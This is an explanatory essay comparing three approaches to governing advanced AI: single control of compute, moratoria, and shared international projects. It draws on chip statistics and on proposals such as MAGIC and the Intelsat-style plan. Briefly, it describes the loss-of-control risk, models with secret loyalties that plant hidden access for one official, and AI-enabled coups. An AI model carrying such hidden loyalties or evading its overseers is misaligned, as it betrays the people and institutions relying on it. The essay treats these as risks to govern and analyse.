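# Compute control, moratoria and shared safety projects: three approaches to advanced AI compared

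## Three approaches and the role of computing power

The governance of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) concerns who may build the most capable AI systems, how fast, and under whose supervision. Developers build these systems by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips, so much of the debate is about those chips. There are three common kinds of proposal. The first would create a single controller, which could be a state, a coalition or an international body, to decide who may use large amounts of high-end computing power and for what. The second is a moratorium, meaning any agreed limit on advancing AI. It can be a halt, in which the parties stop making general AI more capable until stated conditions are met, or a slowdown, in which capabilities advance at a limited pace. The third is a shared project, a laboratory or research programme that several states fund and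 govern together.

Compute control concerns who may hold the chips, a moratorium concerns whether training continues at the frontier (the level of the most capable models of the day), and a shared safety project concerns who builds advanced AI. Answering one of these questions leaves the others largely open.

| Approach | Who may hold the chips? | Does frontier training continue? | Who builds? |
|---|---|---|---|
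| Single controller | One body, or those it permits | Open | Open |
| Halt | Open | No, until conditions are met | Nobody, at the frontier |
| Slowdown | Open | Yes, at a limited pace | Open |
| Shared project | Open | Open | Several states jointly, with or without competitors |

Control over computing power does not determine whether AI development slows down or speeds up. If the United States and its allies gathered all high-end chips under one agency, the agency could forbid new training for ten years, or it could train faster than any company does today.

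If the United States and China agreed to a halt but let companies keep their data centres to serve existing customers, each government would want assurance that no large site in the other's territory was training new models, because the chips that run a chatbot can also train its successor. Negotiators might well place the chips under a joint custodian, and the halt would then depend on central control. A slowdown might need less, perhaps a cap on the size of training runs.

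A shared project may or may not put advanced AI under a single controller. If ten states fund a laboratory while companies keep building their own systems, the laboratory resembles CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, which does not stop anyone else from building an accelerator. If those states outlaw frontier training everywhere else and can enforce the ban, their laboratory has a monopoly and they become a single controller.

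Proponents of all three approaches hope to reduce some mix of four risks. The first is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues ends its developers did not intend and people can no longer correct it or switch it off. This is a failure of alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. The second is misuse, in which a person uses a capable AI system to do harm, and it does not require a failure of alignment. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, without human input. The third is war between rivals, since a state that expects its adversary to gain a decisive advantage from AI has a motive to strike or sabotage first.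 The fourth is concentration of power, because a small group with AI that can do the work of officials and soldiers would need much less cooperation from everyone else. The approaches do not reduce these risks equally, and putting AI under a single controller may make the fourth worse.

### Compute, training and inference

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, together with the chips that supply it. Training builds a model by repeatedly testing its output against data or a score and adjusting its weights, a very large set of numbers, to improve the results. Inference is running the finished model to do work, such as answering a question or writing software. The same chips can generally do both.

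Researchers measure the compute used in a training run in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). The total matters because of scaling laws, which Heim, Anderljung and colleagues explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*. Performance on the training objective, such as predicting the next word, improves predictably as compute increases. According to Our World in Data, the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The true record may be higher, because about half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones.

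Where a developer publishes no total, one way to estimate it is from the hardware, as Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* describes. The calculation is

C = N × P × u × t

where C is the total in FLOP, N the number of chips, P the peak operations per second of each chip, u the fraction of that peak the developer achieves in practice, and t the time in seconds. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common number format. If a developer achieves 40% of that, 300,000 H100s would need about three months to perform 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. A single H100 would need more than 70,000 years. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, each an amount of computing power equal to one H100.

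Many companies are involved in turning a chip design into a working data centre. A company such as Nvidia designs the chip, and a manufacturer etches the design onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes Nvidia's leading chips. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns. Packaging plants join the processor to fast memory, most of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Server makers assemble the packages into racks, and data-centre operators install and connect them and supply power and cooling. The operator may be the AI developer itself or a cloud company that rents capacity to developers.

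### Why chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms

Compute is one of three main inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms. Heim and colleagues argue that it is the easiest of the three to govern, mostly because of its physical properties.

Computing power on this scale is detectable because its electricity use is hard to hide from grid operators and the building that houses it is hard to hide from satellites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, used 200,000 chips, had hardware that cost $7 billion, and needed 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households. At the same power per chip, the 300,000-chip run above would draw about 450 megawatts.

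Compute is also excludable, since a supplier can refuse to deliver chips and an owner can lock them away. Algorithms and data are harder to withhold, because a researcher can publish an algorithm or take it to another employer, and anyone with access to a dataset can copy it. Nor can anyone recall a finished model such as GLM 5.3 from the people who have downloaded it. Compute is quantifiable too. An inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs, whereas no comparable unit exists for the value of an algorithm.

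A handful of firms, and often just one, dominate several steps of the chip supply chain, so a government that wants to know where new chips go has few companies to monitor.

Heim and colleagues also describe tools that correspond fairly closely to the three approaches. Several parties could share a cryptographic "start switch" for the largest training runs, with votes and vetoes, much as permissive action links prevent one person from arming a nuclear weapon. An alliance of governments could buy a large reserve of compute and release it faster or slower to influence the pace of progress. Governments could also direct compute to chosen research, or to academics and poorer countries that lack it. The nineteen co-authors, some of them at OpenAI, warn that many of these mechanisms have had only cursory study.

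They also concede that compute controls become less effective over time, because better algorithms and chips keep lowering the cost of reaching any given level of ability. This matters little for monitoring the leading developers, who will probably still need the most compute. It matters much more for keeping everyone below a fixed level of danger, since smaller and smaller clusters will be able to reach that level. Some specialised systems already need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. On the assumptions used above, a hundred H100s could do that in a month. Rules strict enough to catch a dangerous model of that size would also catch many harmless ones.

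### Who has the chips

Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's chips supply much of the rest, according to January 2026 estimates in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Google has been gaining since then. Bogaart and colleagues report that Broadcom, which produces Google's chips, shipped twice as much compute in them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 as in its second.

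According to Epoch AI's data on chip imports, 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. The gap is widening, with the US share of new compute rising to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same data (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China holds about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but they are weaker, partly because of US export controls. Epoch AI rates Huawei's Ascend 910B at roughly a third of an H100, and the H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with the export rules, at about 15% of one. Epoch could trace the deliveries through customs records because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan. These records list the declared destination, so smuggled chips may be counted towards the wrong country.

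The largest sites are just as unevenly distributed. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that Epoch counted more than 60 very large AI data centres in operation or under construction in July 2026, three of them in China. Together they represent about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of deployed AI compute, which implies a world total of some 44 million. A training run on 300,000 H100s would therefore use less than 1% of the world's stock. This complicates the argument from detectability, because although the building that houses a frontier training run is easy to spot, the run uses only a small share of the world's AI compute, most of which is outside the very large sites.

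Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, down from roughly sixfold growth in 2023. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reports that the capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. An agreement that counted chips but ignored what newer chips do better would miss almost half of the growth in agent capacity.

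### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

The three approaches predate current AI models, but they have become urgent because of evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research. If this acceleration compounds, it could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and progress becomes very rapid. The result might be superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. During such rapid progress, governments might have months to negotiate what normally takes years.

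METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's report of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. On METR's original chart, the horizon of the leading models doubled every four months. The November update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. The models' judgement lags behind these abilities. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. This gap matters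 because designing good experiments is a large part of research.

Two weeks earlier, METR had examined Anthropic from the inside. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible readings.

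In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) disputes what people infer from such measurements. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times longer than those OpenAI recorded in its own work and 41 times longer than Google's. If horizons in real work doubled every four months, as on METR's original chart, a 33-fold gap would amount to a delay of only about twenty months. However, Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has been growing more slowly than that. If so, the delay is longer and still increasing.

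How much chip controls could slow an intelligence explosion depends on whether a lack of compute holds back research. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling of speed without an obvious compute shortage rules out the strongest claims that experiments would be the bottleneck, but that a shortage could still slow research later. In that case, whoever rations chips can slow the process. Otherwise, a company could keep accelerating with the chips it already has, and restricting new sales would come too late.

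## The case for a single controller of advanced AI chips

A single controller of advanced AI chips could slow AI research by rationing them. This is a reason to have one only if the companies that hold the chips now would otherwise go too fast. People who favour a single controller expect that they would, mainly because of competition.

### From racing to central control

Suppose two companies are each a year away from a much more capable model, and each could spend three extra months testing it. If only one does, the other releases an untested model first. The careful company loses customers, and the public faces much the same danger. Both companies can foresee this, so both may skip the tests, even if each would have run them if the other had agreed to do the same.

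Anthropic gave roughly this reason for weakening one of its promises. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The third version of the policy, released in February 2026, dropped that pledge (Anthropic, 2026). According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company's main justification was a collective action problem, since the level of risk depends on what every leading developer does. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI had already made a similar exception in April 2025. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements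 if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce any such change. Both companies thus made their caution depend partly on their rivals', though neither policy proves that a company has released a dangerous model because of competition.

A single controller removes this pressure as far as its authority extends. A company that leads its closest domestic rival by two months and its closest foreign rival by nine can delay for only two months before someone overtakes it. If the government merges the domestic companies, the combined project can delay for up to nine. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, discusses using some of the lead this way in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He doubts that ordinary regulation could do this, because during an intelligence explosion someone might have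 to decide within days whether ambiguous alignment tests justify postponing a training run by three months, while intelligence reports suggest that China has just stolen the current model.

Theft of a finished model's weights wipes out the lead, because anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, a claim outsiders can hardly check. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a more cautious finding by the RAND Corporation that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing weights. A controller with only a few sites to defend could vet the staff, guard the buildings and disconnect the most sensitive machines from the internet.

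Whoever controls the chips can also stop a training run partway through, by cutting off access to the cluster if tests on the half-trained model reveal a dangerous ability. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, think that checks on finished models come too late, because a system's abilities can improve rapidly during training. The controller can shut down a finished model too, since it needs chips for inference, unless someone has copied it to hardware elsewhere.

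### A single national project

Aschenbrenner expected the United States to have a government AI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The laboratories might keep their legal form and work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. At the end of 2026, the laboratories are still separate private companies.

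He offers this mainly as a forecast, but he also thinks it is the least bad option, partly because of who would otherwise be in command. A chief executive with sole control of superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. The US military could also seize power if it chose to, but centuries-old courts, laws and habits, including officers' refusal of illegal orders, prevent it. He notes that the special governance structures of AI laboratories collapsed the first time anyone tested them. Civilian uses would come later, as they did when Boeing used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner.

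The legal route might be the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept contracts for national defence. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a government could use it to claim, without nationalising any company, so much compute that nobody else could train a frontier model. People disagree about whether a president could do this in practice, especially without Congress or the courts.

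Hastings-Woodhouse asks how a centralised American AI project could avoid disaster, but takes no position on whether the United States should centralise development. A board of technical experts, with authority from Congress, would approve or refuse each new training run. Engineers as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Staff would report on a model's abilities at regular intervals and whenever effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) had grown by a set multiple. Company policies at the time used multiples between two and six. Urgent warnings would travel through a channel modelled on CRITIC, the American system for critical intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The project would also prepare for insiders trying to seize power.

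Some advocates of national control don't rely on the argument about racing. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026), Ackerman mainly objects to letting a few very rich owners control such a dangerous technology.

### An international body that holds the chips

A national project ends the race between American companies but not the one between the United States and China. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence*, a 2026 essay, proposes a controller that would cover both. Under its Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, states would set up an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR) and let it gather most frontier compute into a few monitored sites, starting with the largest existing data centres. AI research using more than a set amount of compute could take place only at those sites.

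The IOCCR would control inference as well as training, because a cap on training alone would not stop states from competing to automate. If the United States and China had equally capable AI, either could still pull ahead by handing over more of its factories, ministries and armed forces to AI, because human decisions would be the slowest step. States would then have a motive to take people out of government. A government that no longer needed its citizens' labour or taxes would also have less reason to listen to them, as often happens in countries that depend on oil revenue. A body that allocated inference chips and monitored their use might relieve the pressure to automate.

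A member that misused AI or refused an inspection would lose access first to the most advanced models, then to all advanced models, and in the gravest cases to compute itself. Each heavier penalty would require a larger vote. Perhaps 30% of the members, acting together, could switch off compute remotely, and a sufficiently large minority could impose a pause that the organisation opposed. As a last resort a state could bomb a data centre, so the IOCCR would build them far from cities. The low voting threshold would prevent a majority from shielding a dangerous project, but it would also let any three members of a ten-member body shut down the world's most advanced AI, whatever their motives.

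The IOCCR's government would be modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s, which had a strong executive, a council of ministers that could constrain the executive on key decisions, and a parliament that could dismiss it. The IOCCR could use advanced AI itself only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer and building defences. Later it would hand back more compute to its members, under quotas that reflected population and need better than today's distribution does. The United States has received 72% of the compute delivered since 2022, and a quota based on population alone would give it about 4%.

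The author is unsure whether the whole approach would do more good than harm. If the IOCCR fails to attract enough members in time, his or her tentative second choice is a US-led alliance of democracies that pools its chips and pauses at about the point where AI can automate AI research.

### An international project with a monopoly

MAGIC, the consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed in October 2023, would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Governments would ban training runs above a fixed size everywhere else and order cloud companies, which already track the size of their customers' jobs, to refuse such runs. Over time, members would compile a directory of advanced chips and deny chips, designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that also proposes MAGIC, combines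 the ban with a laboratory because, with a global cap on compute, the consortium could study how to control powerful AI without racing anyone.

Inside the laboratory, researchers would start with models no more capable than existing ones and look for designs whose limits they could prove. They would move on to more capable systems only if they succeeded, and would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that such designs could not compete with ordinary ones given more compute. This is probably the best argument for the monopoly, since a safer but weaker kind of AI can stay in use only if nobody is free to build the stronger kind. They also want secrecy, since a technique for getting the same ability out of a smaller model would make the largest models more dangerous if it leaked.

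Many countries could join the ban and share the results, while far fewer people would have access to the research itself. The first results would be scientific advances like AlphaFold, because the consortium could share a discovery with another member at almost no cost. The proposal concedes that a single laboratory may explore fewer ideas, and allows for a network of up to ten laboratories. It sets aside political feasibility.

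The 10²⁴ FLOP limit on outside training, suggested in 2023, is out of date. GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is about 940 times higher. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 300,000 H100s would pass the limit in under two and a half hours, and 1,000 would pass it in a month. Enforcing the limit today would mean monitoring a great many medium-sized clusters.

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, starts from what the United States might accept. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out his plan for an "Intelsat for AGI". He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The main idea, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is to give other countries real influence over a few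 decisions and leave the rest to the United States.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, tells the history of Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States could have built the network alone in the 1960s, but it chose partners because it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War and because satellites are of little use without ground stations abroad. Two years after Congress authorised the scheme, the United States and a small group of allies signed an interim agreement. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965, covered every inhabited continent by 1969, and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade.

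| | Intelsat's interim agreement (1964) | Forethought's proposal (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| US share of votes | 60.1% at first, never below 50.5% | 52% |
| Major decisions | US votes plus 12.5%; on some matters 8.5% after 60 days without agreement | Two-thirds of votes, and two-thirds of founding members |
| Who does the building | Companies under contract | One or more AI companies under contract |
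| End of the interim terms | New agreement in force in 1973, with the US capped at 40% | Within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that is sooner |

The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, together with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply chain. Other countries could buy in later. Taiwan makes Nvidia's leading chips but is left out of the founding group to improve the odds that China would join.

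Votes would be proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would together hold 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and the project would sell the remaining 23% in stages. The United States could decide most questions alone. For major ones, such as when to deploy a model or which principles to align it with, it would need nearly all the other founders' votes or some support from later members.

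That check may be weaker than it looks. Companies could buy some of the 23%, but their shares would carry no votes. If companies bought all of it and their shares dropped out of the count, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, slightly more than two-thirds. The main constraint would then be the rule that six of the nine founders must also agree, which appears in MacAskill's summary of the plan but not in his draft treaty.

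The plan also includes physical checks, in case the United States tried to seize the project after building AGI. Half the compute would be outside American territory, and every founding government would have access to a kill switch for the data centres. The founders would each hold part of the encrypted weights, and at least six would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. MacAskill suggests a method such as Shamir's secret sharing, which for nine founders would use a random polynomial of degree five:

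y = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Here k is the decryption key, and each founder receives one point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and therefore k, while five points are compatible with every possible key. This protects a model in storage, but once the founders agree to run it, the weights must be usable in some data centre, and whoever controls that data centre might be able to copy them. The kill switches are meant to cover this case, but MacAskill suspects that the US government would reject them. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a version of the proposal with his notes, he mentions a milder alternative in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

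Under the draft treaty, members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project, and the training would be overseen to verify that the model would not gain the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. The project could change the threshold. The largest training run with a public estimate used 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just below the threshold, so the limit would first affect the next generation of models. Non-members that kept to the same limit and did not attack members would receive a share of the profits, access to some models, and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would cut other non-members off from all AI-related trade.

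MacAskill wants a monopoly because it would give the project more time, make the weights easier to protect, and let the project choose which abilities to develop first. He thinks a pause of even a few months could be hugely valuable if it came late enough. Once AI systems can do research themselves, the project could put huge numbers of them to work on safety, so a month then would produce much more safety work than a month today. To get far enough ahead to pause, he would fund training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. This would bring AGI sooner, which he says he would gladly accept in exchange for more control over the final stages.

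He would limit the United States because a monopoly on AGI might turn into a world government in all but name. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), he and Hadshar point out that whoever builds AGI first must decide whose wishes it follows, and the obvious answer is the project's own board. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the board might be able to automate the economy, disarm every other military and stop anyone else from catching up. They don't predict this, but they can't rule it out, and they would rather have several democracies on the board than one country. Each government would fear losing out to the others and insist on checks, and if one turned authoritarian the rest could resist it.

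They are less worried about leaving most of the world without a vote. They argue that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one. This measures representation on a logarithmic scale, and I see no reason why someone in Nigeria or Brazil should accept it.

MacAskill has become more hesitant about the proposal since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly mild, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. If both turn out to be true, there is much less need for a monopoly.

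### What has to be true

All these plans depend on chips remaining the bottleneck. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* estimates that training becomes about three times more efficient each year, and that better ways of using finished models add roughly another factor of three a year. On the earlier assumptions, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy about 320,000 H100s for ninety days. After three years of threefold gains in training efficiency, about 12,000 chips could produce an equally capable model in the same time. With three years of gains in using finished models as well, about 440 might be enough to match it. Both MAGIC and the IOCCR would lower their thresholds as algorithms improved, and so would have to supervise more and more of the world's ordinary computing.

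The case also requires the controller to be more careful than the companies it replaces, and there is some reason to doubt that a national project would be. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. A project with that purpose would be unlikely to use its lead to improve safety. Washington also has not used the Defense Production Act, the statute that would give a national project its chips, to make AI companies more cautious. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a confrontation in early 2026 between the Department of War and Anthropic over military use of AI. According to jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the department threatened to invoke the act to make Anthropic change its terms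 of service, and eventually designated the company a supply chain risk. This one contract dispute is only weak evidence of how a project with an expert board would behave.

Finally, rivals outside the controller's reach must not speed up enough to cancel the gain. In the earlier example, merging the domestic companies raised the available delay from two months to nine. If the merger alarmed the foreign rival into closing the gap to two months, the project would have no more time than the leading company had before. Aschenbrenner would respond with tighter security and more compute, and MacAskill with a bigger lead and generous terms for countries that stay out. The IOCCR and MAGIC would try to bring the rivals in, as the United States tried and failed to do for atomic energy with the Baruch Plan of 1946.

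## The case against a single controller

Merging the Western AI projects would make AI safer only if the merged project gained time and used it well. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note comparing one American-led project with several, gives reasons to doubt that it would do either. The note offers a best guess that centralising would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate so much power. This guess is very uncertain and is offered mainly so that others can dispute it.

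### Would a merger buy time?

A merger would end competition between Western companies, but Forethought expects this to help less than one might think. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and a government could restrain several companies by regulation without merging them. Competition also has benefits, since it gives companies reasons to look for faults in their rivals' systems, publish safety research to look more responsible than them, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference. Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause suggests that these incentives are weaker than Forethought hopes.

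Pooling American chips in a single project could lengthen the American lead over China, but it could also shorten the lead if China pools its own chips in response and does so more efficiently. Suppose the American merger extends the lead from nine months to twelve, and a Chinese merger then cuts it by four. The lead would then be eight months, shorter than at the start. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could shorten it further, as could Chinese attempts to slow the project, for example by blockading Taiwan.

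A company can't spare eight months when a domestic rival is two months behind. But a government that merged its companies to beat China would also have trouble explaining to voters why the project should stop for half a year.

It is just as unclear whether a single project would improve information security. It would be easier to guard, but it would also be a more tempting target, and spies might attack it earlier, before its defences are ready. Some weaknesses also grow with the number of people and buildings, so a very large project could be easier to penetrate than several small ones. Forethought suspects that centralising would do more to protect the model weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill and a strong motive to keep trying. It also sees no reason in principle why the US government could not secure several companies, or require them to secure themselves.

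The authors therefore expect little benefit to offset the concentration of power, but they acknowledge that they could be wrong in several ways. It may be that only a single project can be made secure enough, that regulation will fail to restrain the companies, or that China lacks the chips to respond. Someone may also design a single project with checks that hold, though the authors had seen no convincing design. Their conclusion also depends on the chance that misaligned AI causes a catastrophe. They put this below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do, and they have not modelled how the risks trade off. A reader who puts it at 50% might accept a much greater concentration of power for a modest gain in safety. The authors are firmer that nobody should be very confident that centralizing would be good.

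They also reject the argument that centralisation is coming anyway and might as well be done early and well. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If a system costs $100 billion to build and the market for it is worth $250 billion, two companies could each build one, split the revenue and make a profit. A government that wants control for national security reasons can get much of it through defence contracts. To stop the leading company from getting too far ahead, regulators could make it sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or sell its competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one.

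Forethought also published MacAskill's plan for an international monopoly. The two positions can be reconciled, because someone could prefer several well-regulated companies to any monopoly and still want a coalition of democracies, rather than the United States alone, to hold the monopoly if there has to be one. The 2024 paper argues that the difference between a good and a bad version of each arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

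### From control of chips to lasting power

Even a controller whose only task is to prevent dangerous training runs can withhold compute that its opponents, like everyone else, need. The harm depends on how widely AI is used. A newspaper that lost access to AI in 2026 would work more slowly, but if AI did most of its research, editing and accounting, it might have to close. Instead of banning the paper, the controller could leave its application for more compute unanswered for a year. If the Department of War had controlled Anthropic's chips during their dispute in early 2026, it could have stopped the company's work altogether.

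*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the report by Heim and colleagues, warns that companies might also lobby a controller to shut out their competitors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) expects academic and open-source researchers to be at risk too. Heim and colleagues see little sign that the few firms that dominate chips and data centres use their power for political ends, though they might in future. A customer whom Amazon turns away can still go to Google or Microsoft, but would have no alternative under a single controller.

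Remote off-switches extend this power across borders. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites Heim's observation that even allied countries might be reluctant to use chips that another government could turn off.

A controller that checks what chips are doing may also learn what their users are doing. The most detailed argument about this concerns *AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a slowdown agreed between the United States and China. The plan would leave private companies in business, and the group denies that it creates a central planner. But it would let governments inspect nearly all AI compute, as a single controller would. According to *AI 2040: Is It Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critical essay, optical taps in data centres would give governments physical access to the readable text of people's questions to AI systems and the systems'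 answers.

To protect privacy, the plan would reserve up to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide for consumer services that keep no record of conversations, and up to 100 million for services that make a looser, probabilistic version of that promise. Another 100 billion could run with no such promise, so the essay points out that the vast majority of compute would be left out. The looser tier is still more than twice the world's present stock of about 44 million H100-equivalents, so today's chatbot use might well fit inside it, but most of the work that companies, campaigns and ministries later handed to AI would not. The essay's more serious objection is that the privacy rules could be dropped while the rest of the deal stayed in place, because the plan's elaborate threats are meant to stop the United States or China from leaving the deal, not from reading their citizens' conversations.

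Séb Krier, who once worked on AI for the UK government, argues that the inspections would catch a country that broke the agreement but not a government that abused its powers. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (AI Futures Project, 2026) quotes this criticism and replies that governments already have these powers. The US president can commandeer a company under the Defense Production Act, block its sales with export controls, and find out what happens in its data centres. The taps would let the public and foreign governments see how companies train AI, which only insiders can see now.

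The reply is somewhat persuasive about training, but less so about users. At present, an American official who wants someone's chatbot conversations usually has to demand them from a company, which can refuse, go to court or tell the press. A permanent tap lets the official get the conversations without making that demand.

*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that fears of surveillance are overblown. Under Plan A, chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register with the government and submit to inspections, much as makers and sellers of controlled medicines such as Xanax do in the United States. Doctors and patients find the rules for these medicines exasperating, but nobody regards them as tyranny. By the essay's guess, chip-making would go from being about as regulated as the average industry to being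 more strictly regulated than 95% of others. AI companies also already read some conversations. After about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the police about a user, OpenAI banned the user, who killed eight people in Canada months later.

The comparison with medicines shows the paperwork Plan A would involve but understates the power it would give governments. No official can switch off every pharmacy in the country at once, whereas Plan A would eventually let either government halt the chips at any time. Even the controlled-drug system records individual patients' prescriptions in a database that doctors across a state can search, and an equivalent record for AI could reveal nearly everything a person is working on. The essay concedes that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power and leave out the parts that spread it.

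A single controller still needs people to deny compute and read conversations. A president who wants to cancel an election needs soldiers, police officers and clerks, and any of them may refuse or leak the plan. If AI can do their jobs, that protection is gone. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three dangers of this kind: AI systems openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a small group's exclusive access to the most capable systems.

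A monopoly makes the last two dangers worse. A company with competitors has to sell its best models to keep its customers, but a lone project can keep its best models to itself. Secret loyalties are also easier to hide when fewer outside experts can look for them. Suppose an engineer trains a model that writes sound code for everyone else but leaves one official a hidden way into military computers. A rival laboratory might discover this and would have a strong reason to publish it. Control of chips adds to the danger because AI workers run on chips, so whoever allocates them decides how many AI soldiers, lawyers and investigators everyone else may have.

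Outside checks also weaken as the controller grows. In its essay on AGI and world government, Forethought considers a private company the developer least likely to end up ruling the world, because the company's own government can watch it and take it over by force. Nobody has that authority over a national project, though other countries might still threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until they received a copy of the weights. A coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would be harder to threaten in either way. Each new member makes a controller more representative but leaves one fewer outsider able to stop it, so the members have to restrain one another.

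Countries that share control of AI may not restrain what each does at home. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that AI could concentrate power further in China's party-state even if China gained no control over the technology worldwide. An international body that gave Beijing a fair share of compute would not address this problem.

### Are chips like uranium?

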